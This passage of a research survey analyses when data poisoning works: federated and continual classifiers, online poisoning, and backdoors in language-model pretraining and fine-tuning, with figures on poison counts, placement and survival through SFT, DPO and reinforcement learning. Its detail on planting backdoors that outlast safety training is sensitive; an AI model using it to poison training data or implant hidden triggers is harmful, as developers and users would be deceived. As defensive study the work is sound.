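*Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) tested a wider range of starting points for poisoning, from round 1 to round 450, and the poisoning continued in every round after it began. The model was a CIFAR-10 image classifier that nearly stopped improving after about 200 rounds. The best starting point was between rounds 100 and 200, when the model was close to convergence but still had time to learn the backdoor. Later starts produced weaker backdoors, though performance on clean images kept improving the longer the attacker waited.

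As in the experiments on simulated robots, starting earlier gave the attacker more poisoned rounds, but the earliest attacks were not the most effective. One reason could be that the attacker fitted the trigger to the shared model when the attack began, and a trigger fitted to an early model may not fit the finished one well. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effects of how easily the model learns the backdoor, how well the trigger fits, and how much poison the attacker can add before training ends.

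These results support a late start only if the attacker can keep participating until the backdoor takes hold. The attacker in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments needed just one round because it could enlarge its update. An attacker who can only change training data, or whose updates the server limits in size, has to begin earlier.

### The case for early attacks

Some research on general damage suggests the opposite. In *Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning* (2021), participants trained on only part of their data in the first rounds and on all of it afterwards. The longer this shortage lasted, the lower the final accuracy, and the paper concludes that no amount of further training could make up for it. The finding held for several models and datasets. But withholding data doesn't train the model on anything false, so these results are at best indirect evidence about poisoning.

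*DeFL* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds a defence on this idea. It treats a round as critical if a measure of gradient size has grown by at least 5% since the previous round. In critical rounds, it excludes every participant that looks malicious. In other rounds, it only reduces their weight, because excluding honest participants by mistake would also harm the model. In the most direct comparison shown for CIFAR-10, an attack reduced the model's accuracy by 7.5 points under DeFL and by 18.3 points under FLDetector, the next best defence.

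The attackers took part throughout training, so that result does not show that the early rounds were more dangerous than later ones. When the team raised the threshold so that fewer rounds counted as critical, accuracy hardly fell. They attribute this to the reduced weights, which still limited suspected participants in the other rounds. The strict early exclusions may therefore have contributed little.

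*Enhancing Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Critical Learning Periods* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests this more directly. The attacker uses twice the usual number of malicious participants in critical rounds and half the usual number in all others. The average number is lower than in a constant attack as long as fewer than a third of rounds are critical. Concentrating existing attacks in this way reduced accuracy by up to 6.85 times as much as keeping them constant, with fewer malicious participants on average.

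This is good evidence that a constant attack wastes effort. It is weaker evidence that early poison does lasting harm, because the attack continues at a lower level after the critical rounds, so the model has no period of clean training in which to recover. The main comparison is also with a constant attack rather than one that concentrates the same effort near the end.

The conflict with the label-flipping results may come from differences between the attacks. Tolpegin and colleagues' attackers only changed labels, and image classifiers recover well from early label errors. The attackers in the two studies of critical periods designed their updates to disrupt the whole model's training, which could interfere with the visual features it was beginning to learn. The learning rate may also matter, because in the DeFL experiments it fell after every round, so later clean updates were less able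 to repair early damage.

### Classifiers that developers keep updating

Many developers continue to train a classifier after its release because the data it has to classify changes. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2023, first circulated in 2022), Li, Bhagoji and colleagues tested how long backdoors survive this further training. They trained image classifiers on half of a dataset, then fine-tuned them 15 times on new images that they gradually altered. At each update, they rotated handwritten digits by another four degrees and shifted the colours of photographs slightly.

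The attacker could poison the data only once, for either the initial training or the first update, and poisoned 10% of it by default. The team defined a backdoor's survivability as the number of later clean updates during which its ASR stayed above 50%. They tested three kinds of backdoor and followed each for 14 updates.

All of the backdoors faded, but those from initial training usually lasted longer than those from fine-tuning. Li and colleagues suggest that full training embeds a backdoor more broadly in the network, but they did not test this directly. The two kinds of training also differ in more than timing. A network trained from scratch can build its features around the poison, while fine-tuning makes smaller changes to existing features.

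This is consistent with the federated results, where early backdoors disappeared and later ones lasted, because "early" means different things in the two cases. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' early attacker poisoned a single round, and the model then did most of its basic learning without the poison. Li and colleagues' attacker poisoned the data throughout initial training, so the model kept training on the backdoor until it converged. The clean updates began only after that and were relatively small. In both studies, the backdoors that lasted were present when the model had nearly finished learning its main task.

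More poison did not always help. For simple models whose loss has a single minimum and curves upwards everywhere, Li and colleagues proved that fine-tuning on clean data from the original distribution removes a backdoor. With a suitable learning rate, the number of steps needed to get within $\epsilon$ of the clean solution is at most about

$$\frac{\alpha\,\gamma_p}{\epsilon\left(\alpha\sigma_p + (1-\alpha)\sigma_b\right)},$$

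where $\alpha$ is the poisoned share of the data, $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_b$ are lower limits on the curvature of the poisoned and clean losses, and $\gamma_p$ is an upper limit on the curvature of the poisoned loss. If $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_b$ are equal, twice the poison means twice the steps. In the neural networks, survivability rose with the amount of poison only up to a point, then fell to zero. The theory doesn't explain this reversal, and Li and colleagues leave it open.

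Backdoors also faded faster when the new images differed more from the old ones, and when the developer used a higher learning rate. Raising the rate from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced survivability to zero, but it also cut accuracy after 15 updates from 92% to 60% on CIFAR-10. A schedule that raised the rate to 0.5 and then lowered it back to zero kept accuracy at 91%, and in most cases the backdoor did not survive even one update.

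*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) found the same effect in federated learning, where higher learning rates for honest participants made backdoors considerably easier to remove. It tested four recent attacks and followed the model for 4,000 further rounds. The learning rate fell by 0.1% per round, to less than 2% of its initial value by the end, so the paper also ran experiments at a constant rate to check that the decline did not distort the results. A backdoor that seems permanent under a standard schedule may persist largely because the learning rate is low.

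### Poisoning a stream of data

Some classifiers, such as a spam filter that updates with each new message, learn continuously from a stream of data. An attacker must decide how much to alter each sample without knowing what will arrive next. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) treats this as a problem of optimal control, the mathematics of finding the best way to steer a changing system. The model's parameters are the state of the system, the attacker's changes steer it, and the learning rule determines how it moves.

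The one-parameter example from earlier shows how the attacker's goal affects the best schedule. Let $\delta_t$ be the shift away from the clean solution and $u_t$ the extra push from a poisoned sample. Each step gives

$$\delta_{t+1} = (1-\eta h)\,\delta_t + \eta\,u_t.$$

Suppose the learning rate $\eta$ and the curvature $h$ are both 0.1, so clean data removes 1% of the shift per step. If only the final model matters, the attack that produces a given shift with the smallest sum of squared pushes makes $u_t$ proportional to $0.99^{T-1-t}$. The push 100 steps before the end is then 37% as large as the last one, and the push 500 steps before the end is less than 1% as large.

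An attacker who wants the model to misbehave throughout has to act at the start. Creating a shift of size $D$ quickly takes pushes totalling about $10D$. Holding it takes another $0.1D$ per step, or $100D$ over 1,000 steps. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, proposed a strategy of this kind, which teaches the model the wrong behaviour first and reinforces it at intervals. Little reinforcement is needed if clean data hardly counteracts the attack. At a curvature of 0.001, holding the shift for 1,000 steps takes pushes totalling only $D$.

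A greedy attacker, who considers only the immediate effect of each change, pushes too weakly in this example because each push keeps affecting the model in later steps. The total effect of a push is 100 times its immediate effect. If the attacker's gain is proportional to the shift, multiplying the immediate gain by 100 corrects the mistake, except near the end of the stream. For this correction, the attacker needs to know how quickly the model forgets, but not which samples are coming.

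Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023) found in *Attacks on Online Learners* that greedy attacks calibrated in a similar way could match attacks that knew the whole future data stream. Keeping upcoming data secret would therefore give little protection against an attacker who can alter samples as they arrive.

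## Does the position of poison within a language model's training run matter?

In the most direct tests so far, the position of a burst of poison hardly mattered in a language model's pretraining but mattered a great deal in fine-tuning. Both findings come from Souly and colleagues, who also ran much larger experiments with the poison at random positions.

### 250 documents at random positions

The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, usually on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger. In total they trained 72 models, with three random seeds per setting and some runs on half or double the usual data. They measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, which is a measure of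 how unpredictable the text is. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably broken text. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough for the attack to succeed.

The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens, or about one document per billion tokens. The smallest model's training data had about one per 48 million tokens. Yet both models learned the backdoor after a similar number of poisoned documents. This could be partly because larger models learn more from each example. But the two smaller models were also about equally vulnerable when trained on half or double the usual amount of data, so the clean text between poisoned documents seems to erase very little of what a model learns from them.

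### Poisoning one model at three points in pretraining

Pretraining a new model for every poison position would be expensive, so the team resumed training from saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, including the optimiser state. They chose a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German because they could measure it straight away. A backdoor for harmful answers would not show until after safety training, because a model without that training continues harmful text anyway.

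At the same low learning rate, the checkpoints from 24%, 50% and 99% of the way through pretraining all needed about four poisoned batches. The number stayed roughly the same when each checkpoint used its original learning rate, which was higher earlier in the run, although the results from the earliest checkpoint became noisier.

The test could easily have missed a small effect of position. Each batch held 1,024 samples, all poisoned, so four batches contained about 4,100 poisoned samples, and a difference of a few hundred would hardly show. The earliest checkpoint also came almost a quarter of the way through pretraining, so the first few percent of training, when small image classifiers are most sensitive to disturbances, remain untested.

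### What clean training removes first

The team tested how long the backdoor lasted by poisoning the last checkpoint with five batches and then finishing the original pretraining on clean data, which took about 1,000 steps. The ASR fell roughly logarithmically, so it dropped about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. In the earlier one-parameter example, a shift fades geometrically, which is much faster in the long run. A shift spread over many directions with very different curvatures could produce the slower decline, because it would fade early in the steep directions and hardly at all in the flat ones.

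Near-trigger accuracy recovered much faster, to almost 100%, probably because ordinary text contains many odd phrases followed by more English. After this clean training, the model's accuracy on eight standard benchmarks was within one percentage point of the original model's, so neither near-trigger tests nor these benchmarks would have revealed the backdoor.

How fast a backdoor fades also depends on how the poison was mixed in. Starting from the halfway checkpoint, Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned samples in a batch and how often such batches came. They trained three of these mixtures until the ASR was close to 100%, then continued on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The three backdoors faded differently, and one weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, the researchers drew no conclusion.

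Part of the explanation may be that the ASR cannot rise above 100%. Two models at that ceiling can differ in how far the poison has moved them, and the one that moved further can lose more before its ASR drops. The ceiling alone would not make the curves cross, but they could cross if different parts of a shift fade at different speeds. Suppose half of model A's shift shrinks to 37% of its size every 200 steps and the other half every 20,000 steps, while model B's whole shift shrinks to 37% every 3,000 steps. After 500 steps, 53% of A's shift remains and 85% of B's. After 3,000 steps, 43% of A's remains and 37% of B's. A tester who measured the ASR only right after the poisoning could not have predicted which backdoor would last.

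### Early, late and shuffled poison in fine-tuning

Position clearly mattered in the Llama experiment. At a constant learning rate, shuffled poison worked best, a late block of 100 or more poisoned samples worked nearly as well, and an early block mostly failed.

Each block also contained one ordinary refusal for every poisoned sample, and the rest of the data consisted of harmless instructions. The training after an early block therefore never directly contradicted the backdoor, but it still removed it. After 100,000 clean samples, the ASR was close to zero, however many poisoned samples the model had seen. This is about 3,100 steps at 32 samples per batch (the paper gives 32,000, which does not fit its batch size). A backdoor can therefore fade without contradicting data, although such data, as in the team's simulated alignment training, can remove it with far fewer samples.

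When the learning rate fell in a straight line, the late block mostly failed too. With 100 poisoned samples in a run of 10,000, the block takes up the last 2% of the run, where a rate that falls to zero averages only 1% of its starting value. The early block was trained at nearly the full rate, and the clean steps after it were on average half as large as at a constant rate, but the backdoor still did not last. Shuffled poison worked about as well as it had at a constant rate, since much of it arrived while the rate was still high.

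With shuffled poison, the amount of clean data again hardly mattered. For $k$ poisoned samples in a dataset of $n$, the team fitted the curve

$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}}.$$

According to this curve, reaching an 80% attack success rate takes about 30 poisoned samples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. Clean data between poisoned samples therefore makes little difference, but a long stretch of it after the last poisoned sample can erase the backdoor.

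### Did twenty samples really work better at the start?

One result from the Llama experiment does not fit this pattern. Twenty poisoned samples were enough at the start of training but not at the end. The two runs differed only in whether the harmless training came before or after the poison. The team concludes that harmless training makes a new backdoor harder to learn but does not completely remove an old one. As support, they note that a late block needed fewer poisoned samples in a run of 1,000 samples than in a run of 10,000. They have no good explanation for why harmless training would have this effect.

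The evidence that early poison beats late poison in small amounts is thin. In the caption of a figure that compares the three positions, the team describes poison at the start as mostly ineffective for both dataset sizes. That description and the finding can both be true if 20 early samples left a weak backdoor that larger numbers hardly strengthened. But the team tested the blocks at fewer sample counts than the shuffled poison, to save computation, and around 20 samples a small difference in the count can change the ASR a lot. In a run of 10,000, the fitted curve for shuffled poison gives an ASR of 11% for 10 poisoned samples, 55% for 20 and 78% for 30.

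The optimiser could also have produced this result. Adam and its variants, the usual choice for fine-tuning, average each gradient with earlier ones. At the usual setting, a gradient contributes only a tenth of its weight at its own step and the rest over the steps that follow. Twenty poisoned samples and their twenty refusals fill little more than one step, so if they come last, the run would end before most of their gradient was applied. At the start, Adam has no earlier gradients to average and applies the first one at full weight. Averaging would not explain why a late block needed fewer samples in the shorter run, so earlier training may also matter. Adding a dozen clean steps after the late block would show how much of the effect comes from averaging.

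The Pythia test showed no such effect of earlier training, but it was too coarse to reveal a difference of a few dozen samples.

### Why shuffled poison works so well

Souly and colleagues suggest that to learn an attack, a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, not just enough poisoned samples. Their evidence is that in the Pythia mixtures, batches with a higher share of poison took more poisoned samples to reach the same attack success rate. A thousand poisoned samples are spread over about ten batches if they make up 10% of each, but only two if they make up half. The gradients of samples in the same batch largely repeat each other because they are computed on the same parameters. Samples in the next batch act on a model that has already been updated, so they can teach it what the first batch did not.

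The number of poisoned samples still matters somewhat, because the attack needed slightly fewer steps when each poisoned batch contained more of them. Placing up to four clean batches between poisoned batches did not change the number of poisoned samples needed. The team expects these findings to matter only when batches contain many poisoned samples, which is unlikely in a real attack on pretraining.

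The same idea could explain the Llama results. For 100 poisoned samples in a run of 10,000, the three placements compare as follows:

| Placement | Steps that contain poison | Clean steps after the last poison |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | about 86 | about 3 |
| Block at the start | 7 | about 306 |
| Block at the end | 7 | 0 |

Shuffled poison is spread over twelve times as many separate training steps as either block, and it has almost no time to fade. Its advantage over a late block is therefore weak evidence about the effect of position. Comparing the two blocks with each other is a fairer test because they are equally concentrated.

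Clean data can even help a model learn a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, but every prompt contained the same name. A model trained only on these lists never answered in German, even after as many training steps as the team used for the largest mixture of these lists and ordinary ones. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists, whose prompts contained other names or no name, the model answered in German on 72% of the test prompts that contained the original name and on none of the others.

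They suggest that the clean lists show the model that the German goes with the trigger rather than the task. If every sample combines the two, the model cannot tell which one goes with the German. Shuffling provides this contrast between clean and poisoned samples throughout a run. In the Llama experiment, however, the blocks already paired every poisoned sample with a refusal, so contrast probably explains little of the gap there. Clarke and colleagues mixed their clean and poisoned data together, so their results don't show whether clean data would help as much if it all came before or after the poison.

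### Whole pretraining runs with text in one quarter

The Pythia tests covered only short bursts of poison. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) compared positions over whole pretraining runs, though with ordinary text instead of backdoors. The researchers trained six one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into one quarter or one half of each run, some of them up to 256 times.

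The model given the insertions only in the first quarter of training had learned them and then forgotten them by the end, as its checkpoints showed. The model given them only in the last quarter memorised more than one given them throughout. For the Llama backdoor, by contrast, even spacing worked at least as well as late placement. The sizes of the blocks may explain the difference. A quarter of a pretraining run has enough steps for concentrated text to get many separate updates, while the late block in the Llama run had only seven.

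Wei and colleagues also found that models memorised less of the same inserted text when the corpus was five times as large. Souly and colleagues found no such dilution for backdoors when they quadrupled the clean data for models of a fixed size. New text may gradually overwrite a model's memory of an old book passage because the two use similar words and grammar, but it may leave the model's response to a rare trigger unchanged. If so, Wei and colleagues' advice that developers place sensitive data early, so that the model forgets it, may work less well for suspected poison.

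Other pretraining experiments provide little evidence on whether a backdoor's position matters. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, planted backdoors in a model with 1.5 billion parameters but spread the poison evenly, and Hu and colleagues assumed random positions, so neither team repeated the comparison of early, late and shuffled backdoor samples. In the same run, Bordt and Pawelczyk also marked selected training data with random noise. They could detect the later marks more easily in the finished model, which they interpret as a bias towards recent data.

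### How steady poison builds up

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, September 2026) considers poison that makes up a fixed share $\epsilon$ of the data throughout training. It measures general damage, as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, rather than the success of a backdoor. In the paper's pretraining runs, this damage grew approximately as $\epsilon^a$, where $a$ was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

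This exponent is surprising. They prove that small amounts of poison should do damage proportional to $\epsilon^2$ if the loss depends smoothly on $\epsilon$ around a well-defined minimum. They attribute the difference in exponents to the many directions in which a language model's loss is almost flat.

Take one direction with curvature $\lambda$, in which the poison pushes constantly. After training for a time $T$, the shift is proportional to

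$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda}.$$

Here $T$ is the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far. The shift grows steadily at first, then levels off at $1/\lambda$, where the clean data balances the push. In steep directions this happens soon, but in flat ones the shift keeps growing. With enough nearly flat directions, the poison's total influence $I$ grows as a power of training time:

$$I(T) \propto T^{\gamma}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

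If $\gamma$ is 0.5, for example, training four times as long on equally poisoned data doubles the influence.

The theory starts from a checkpoint late in training, and damage already present at that point fades as a different power of $T$, $T^{-\beta_{\text{in}}}$. With an exponent of 0.5, $T$ must increase a hundredfold to reduce the damage to a tenth. This decline is far slower than geometric fading and resembles that of the Pythia backdoor.

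Halder and colleagues' equations suggest that, for equal pushes, late poison should do the most general damage, evenly spread poison less, and early poison the least, though they do not make this comparison themselves. The reason is that a clean period of length $r$ after the poison stops shrinks the shift in each direction by a factor of $e^{-\lambda r}$. Memorised text in the Hubble models followed this order. The Llama backdoor did not, since the late block was never clearly more effective than shuffled poison and needed far more samples to work at all. The theory adds up small pushes, so it leaves out any effect that one poisoned step has on what the model learns from the next.

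The theory also rests on assumptions that nobody has fully tested. It assumes that the optimiser's rescaling of the gradients stays fixed over the period in question and that the model stays close to the checkpoint, which rules out early pretraining. Halder and colleagues found evidence for the many flat directions in a model with 168 million parameters, but they assumed how strongly the poison pushes in those directions, and the exponent $\gamma$ follows directly from that assumption. The theory therefore explains how poison could build up as a power of training time, but does not show that it does so in a real language model.

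## Can poison from one training stage survive the later ones?

Some poison survives every later stage of a language model's training, while some disappears in the first clean stage. After pretraining, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training (DPO, or PPO with a reward model) and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Each stage has its own data, format and learning rate, so a backdoor has to withstand larger changes than it would within a single training run.

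In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned one stage and the later stages were clean. The results conflict:

| Study | Poisoned stage | Planted behaviour | Clean training afterwards | Effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* | Pretraining | Writing gibberish | SFT, DPO | Up to 100% of triggered responses |
| *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* | Pretraining | Answering harmful requests | SFT, DPO | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
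| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Switching to German | Simulated alignment | Almost none |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | Running a harmful command | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 10.5% or 92.7% of prompts, depending on the trigger |
| Sanderson and colleagues | SFT | Answering harmful requests | DPO or PPO | Almost none |

### Four behaviours planted in pretraining

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* allows the cleanest comparison between behaviours because each attack had the same poison rate and later training. The researchers pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained the models on helpful and safe responses, first with SFT and then with DPO.

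The gibberish backdoor survived both stages and had a clear effect even at a poison rate of 0.001%. Another backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose private instructions. In models with more than a billion parameters, this backdoor leaked more text than a handwritten attack extracted from clean models. Bordt and Pawelczyk later reproduced both backdoors in a model pretrained on about twice as much text. A third attack, which had no trigger, biased the model towards one product or towards a false answer to a factual comparison, and this bias also survived.

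The fourth attack was meant to make the models answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. After safety training, the poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones. But the trigger still changed their responses drastically and often made them incoherent, so safety training had not erased every trace of the poison. The safety classifier did not detect this change because it checked only for unsafe content. The models may have been too weak to learn the complex behaviour the attack intended, since they had received only about 5% of a full pretraining run.

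### Training against the planted behaviour

In the Pythia experiment, switching to German stood in for harmful behaviour, so Souly and colleagues used 2,000 German questions with English answers to stand in for safety training. After 250 training steps on these, the attack success rate was close to zero, whether or not the model had first gone through general instruction training.

They repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo, where they had planted the backdoor during fine-tuning with 90 or 180 poisoned samples out of 10,000. 100 of the German questions were enough to bring the attack success rate below 30%, but not to zero.

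These tests favour the defender, because every example trained the model against the exact behaviour the attacker had planted. Developers do train models to refuse harmful requests, but they would have no reason to train against an unexpected switch to German unless they suspected it. Souly and colleagues call the earlier evidence on persistence inconclusive, and they did not show that their own backdoors survive realistic later training.

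### Following an agent backdoor through four stages

Hu and colleagues trained command-line agents of three sizes, with three runs for each combination of size, trigger and type of poison. The last training stage used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts each task several times and training reinforces the attempts that score better than the others.

They tested two kinds of trigger. A rare string practically never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to place it where the agent will read it. An ordinary string is harmless-looking text that can turn up in a user's own request. The table gives the share of prompts on which the agent produced the harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts, averaged over three runs:

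| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string, 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary string, 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary string, 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
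| Rare string, 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Models pretrained without poison never produced the command, with or without a trigger.

The backdoor became much stronger during clean SFT because that is when the model learns the agent's conversation format. Before SFT, the model scores about zero in that format on ordinary command-line tasks too. The low figures after pretraining therefore don't show how well the model had learned the connection between trigger and command. Testing the model by having it continue an ordinary document might have revealed that connection earlier.

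The three runs behind the largest model's 30.2% average also differed widely. One run was already at 85.0% after pretraining, while the other two were at about 4% and 1%. After SFT, all three were between 83.8% and 97.7%. A developer who tested for this backdoor right after pretraining would have found it easily in one model and could have missed it in the other two.

Larger models were more vulnerable with both triggers. All sizes trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text in these runs, so the comparison is fair. Some additional single runs, in which the amount of text grew with model size, don't fit this pattern. With 50,000 rare-string documents, the 1.7-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 20.8% of prompts after GRPO, compared with 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter agent. The smaller model produced it far less often on average in the main runs, even though they used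 about ten times as many poisoned documents. For rare triggers, chance differences between runs may matter as much as model size.

With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor failed completely at every model size. Souly and colleagues found that 250 were enough for a gibberish backdoor, but they measured success during pretraining, without any later stages, and their documents were about eight times as long. A specific command is also harder to learn than gibberish. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, the largest model still produced the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string, and on none of the prompts without it.

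Between pretraining and SFT, many developers now add a midtraining phase with a larger share of high-quality text. Hu and colleagues did not include one, and they note that its effect on poison is unknown.

### Poison in two stages

Sanderson and colleagues poisoned SFT and preference training separately and together, using Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. For Qwen3-1.7B, they report these results after DPO:

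| Poisoned share of SFT refusal examples | Poisoned share of DPO pairs | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

They call the two attacks "additive" because poison in either stage raises the final ASR when the other stage is also poisoned. The term doesn't mean that the separate success rates add up, since SFT poison alone achieves nothing after clean DPO. The table doesn't show how best to split poison between the stages, because its percentages refer to different datasets. But it does show that poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples, about 22 samples, can raise the final ASR when DPO is also poisoned, even though the same samples would look harmless after clean DPO.

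With PPO, poisoning the SFT data and poisoning the reward model's data were "complementary" attacks, because neither worked without the other. Poisoning 2% of the SFT refusal examples had almost no effect if the reward model was clean, and poisoning 5% of the reward model's preference pairs had almost no effect if SFT was clean. Together, they produced a strong backdoor in the larger models, but Qwen3-1.7B resisted it even when 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned.

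The difference between DPO and PPO probably comes from where each method gets its training responses. DPO trains on pairs of responses that are already written, so a poisoned pair shows the model a harmful answer directly. PPO trains on responses that the model writes itself. If the model always refuses, a poisoned reward model has no harmful answers to reward. Non-adaptive attackers in ordinary reinforcement learning have the same problem. Poisoned SFT data makes the model write harmful answers, which PPO can then reinforce. Sanderson and colleagues did not test this explanation.

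The researchers conclude that clean preference training only deactivates a backdoor, and that later poison revives it. Their two-stage experiments do not quite show this, because the poisoned preference training replaced the clean training instead of following it. The backdoor had no chance to fade first, so the later poison may have preserved it rather than revived it.

A three-stage experiment provides a better test. The team poisoned SFT, ran clean DPO, and then used PPO with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor did not return in either Llama-3 8B or Qwen3-8B. When the team poisoned DPO instead of SFT, the backdoor persisted through PPO with the poisoned reward model. Clean DPO had apparently weakened the SFT backdoor so much that the poisoned reward model could not restore it.

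Later poison also seems to help earlier poison much less if the two use different triggers. In another test, one attacker poisoned 1% of the SFT data and a second poisoned 1% of the DPO data, each with a different trigger. A clean reward model then scored the responses to harmful requests, giving lower scores to more harmful answers. The average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. With both triggers present, the scores were close to those for the DPO trigger alone.

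Sanderson and colleagues did not try to poison GRPO, because its rewards come from automatic checks rather than preference data. This protects it from poisoned preferences as long as attackers cannot tamper with the tasks or the checks.

### Does later training cover the planted behaviour?

One clean training step with gradient $g_c$ changes the loss on the backdoor by about

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\, g_b^\top g_c,$$

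where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_b$ is the gradient of the backdoor's own loss. A lower $L_b$ means a stronger backdoor. Clean training therefore weakens the backdoor if the two gradients point in opposing directions, and leaves it alone if they are unrelated or if $g_c$ is tiny.

This could explain why the harmful-answer backdoors disappeared. A pretrained model tends to answer harmful requests even without a trigger, so safety training has to change its behaviour a lot, and that change can carry over to requests with the trigger. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, the harmful requests in the poison also came from the same dataset as the later safety training. Simulated alignment worked similarly, since it taught models to answer German questions in English.

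Clean examples do little to train away gibberish, however, because a pretrained model already writes coherent text when there is no trigger. Similarly, nearly half of Hu and colleagues' SFT examples taught the agent to use the command line, but these clean examples had nothing to correct because the agent did not produce the harmful command on ordinary requests to begin with.

Sanderson and colleagues' models already refused harmful requests without the trigger, but clean DPO still removed the backdoor. The DPO loss may explain this. It measures how far the model's preferences have shifted since the start of DPO:

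$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y^-|x)}\right).$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred response to prompt $x$, $y^-$ is the rejected one, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how strongly DPO keeps the model close to its starting point. At the start, $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{sft}}$, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$ for every pair, however firmly the model already refuses. DPO therefore still trains the model against harmful answers when more SFT would change it little. It does not train the model against a harmful command that appears in none of its pairs.

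This account fits most of the results, but nobody has tested it directly. Researchers could do so by planting several behaviours in the same model and varying which ones the later training covers.

### Other explanations for the disagreement

The later training also differed in strength. Hu and colleagues ran DPO for only about 220 steps, at a peak learning rate of one millionth. Their SFT stage ran for about 11,000 steps at a peak rate 40 times as high. Summed over all steps, the learning rate was roughly 2,000 times as large in SFT as in DPO, so it is not surprising that DPO left the backdoor almost unchanged. Sanderson and colleagues used a DPO rate five times as high as Hu and colleagues' and made eight times as many updates for the same number of pairs. Heavier preference training might have weakened the agent backdoor more.

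In the agent experiments, the form of the poison made a large difference. The figures in the table come from declarations, which are ordinary documents that state the link between the trigger and the command as a fact. Hu and colleagues also tried demonstrations, which are sample conversations in which an agent responds to the trigger. After GRPO, the largest model produced the command on 92.7% of ordinary-string prompts when poisoned with declarations, but only 3.2% when poisoned with demonstrations. For the rare string, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%.

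They suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a response learned from demonstrations but leave a belief learned from declarations intact. But the measurements do not show any overwriting. Demonstrations already had almost no effect after pretraining, and their effect never rose above 4% at any later stage, so the models may never have learned a usable backdoor from them. The declarations also came in 50 writing styles and the demonstrations in only 20, and the greater variety could have helped. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, demonstrations were enough to make models produce gibberish, so the choice between demonstrations and declarations may matter less for simple behaviours.

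Model size explains less. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, only the prompt-repeating backdoor clearly grew stronger with size. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, clean preference training removed the SFT backdoor at every size they tested. But as Souly and colleagues note, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) found that backdoors planted by fine-tuning could survive safety training, particularly in larger models. Size was only one of several differences, though. Some of those backdoors made the model insert vulnerabilities into code, which ordinary safety training may hardly cover, and the team planted them with large amounts of malicious data.

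These rates also depend on how successes are counted. Hu and colleagues' 92.7%, and the 10.5% for the rare string, count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts works. Counted per attempt, the rates fall to 50.9% and 1.8%. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per attempt, 32 attempts would succeed at least once on about 44% of prompts. The actual figure was only 10.5%, so the backdoor worked fairly often on a few prompts and never on most. A tester would therefore find it more easily by trying many different prompts once each than by trying a few prompts many times.

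*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* counts any measurable effect as persistence, so a backdoor with a 1.8% success rate would qualify. In Sanderson and colleagues' results, the same rate would look like almost nothing. This difference in counting can explain some of the disagreement about weak backdoors, but not why one backdoor still works in half of all single attempts while another disappears.

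### Repeated fine-tuning after release

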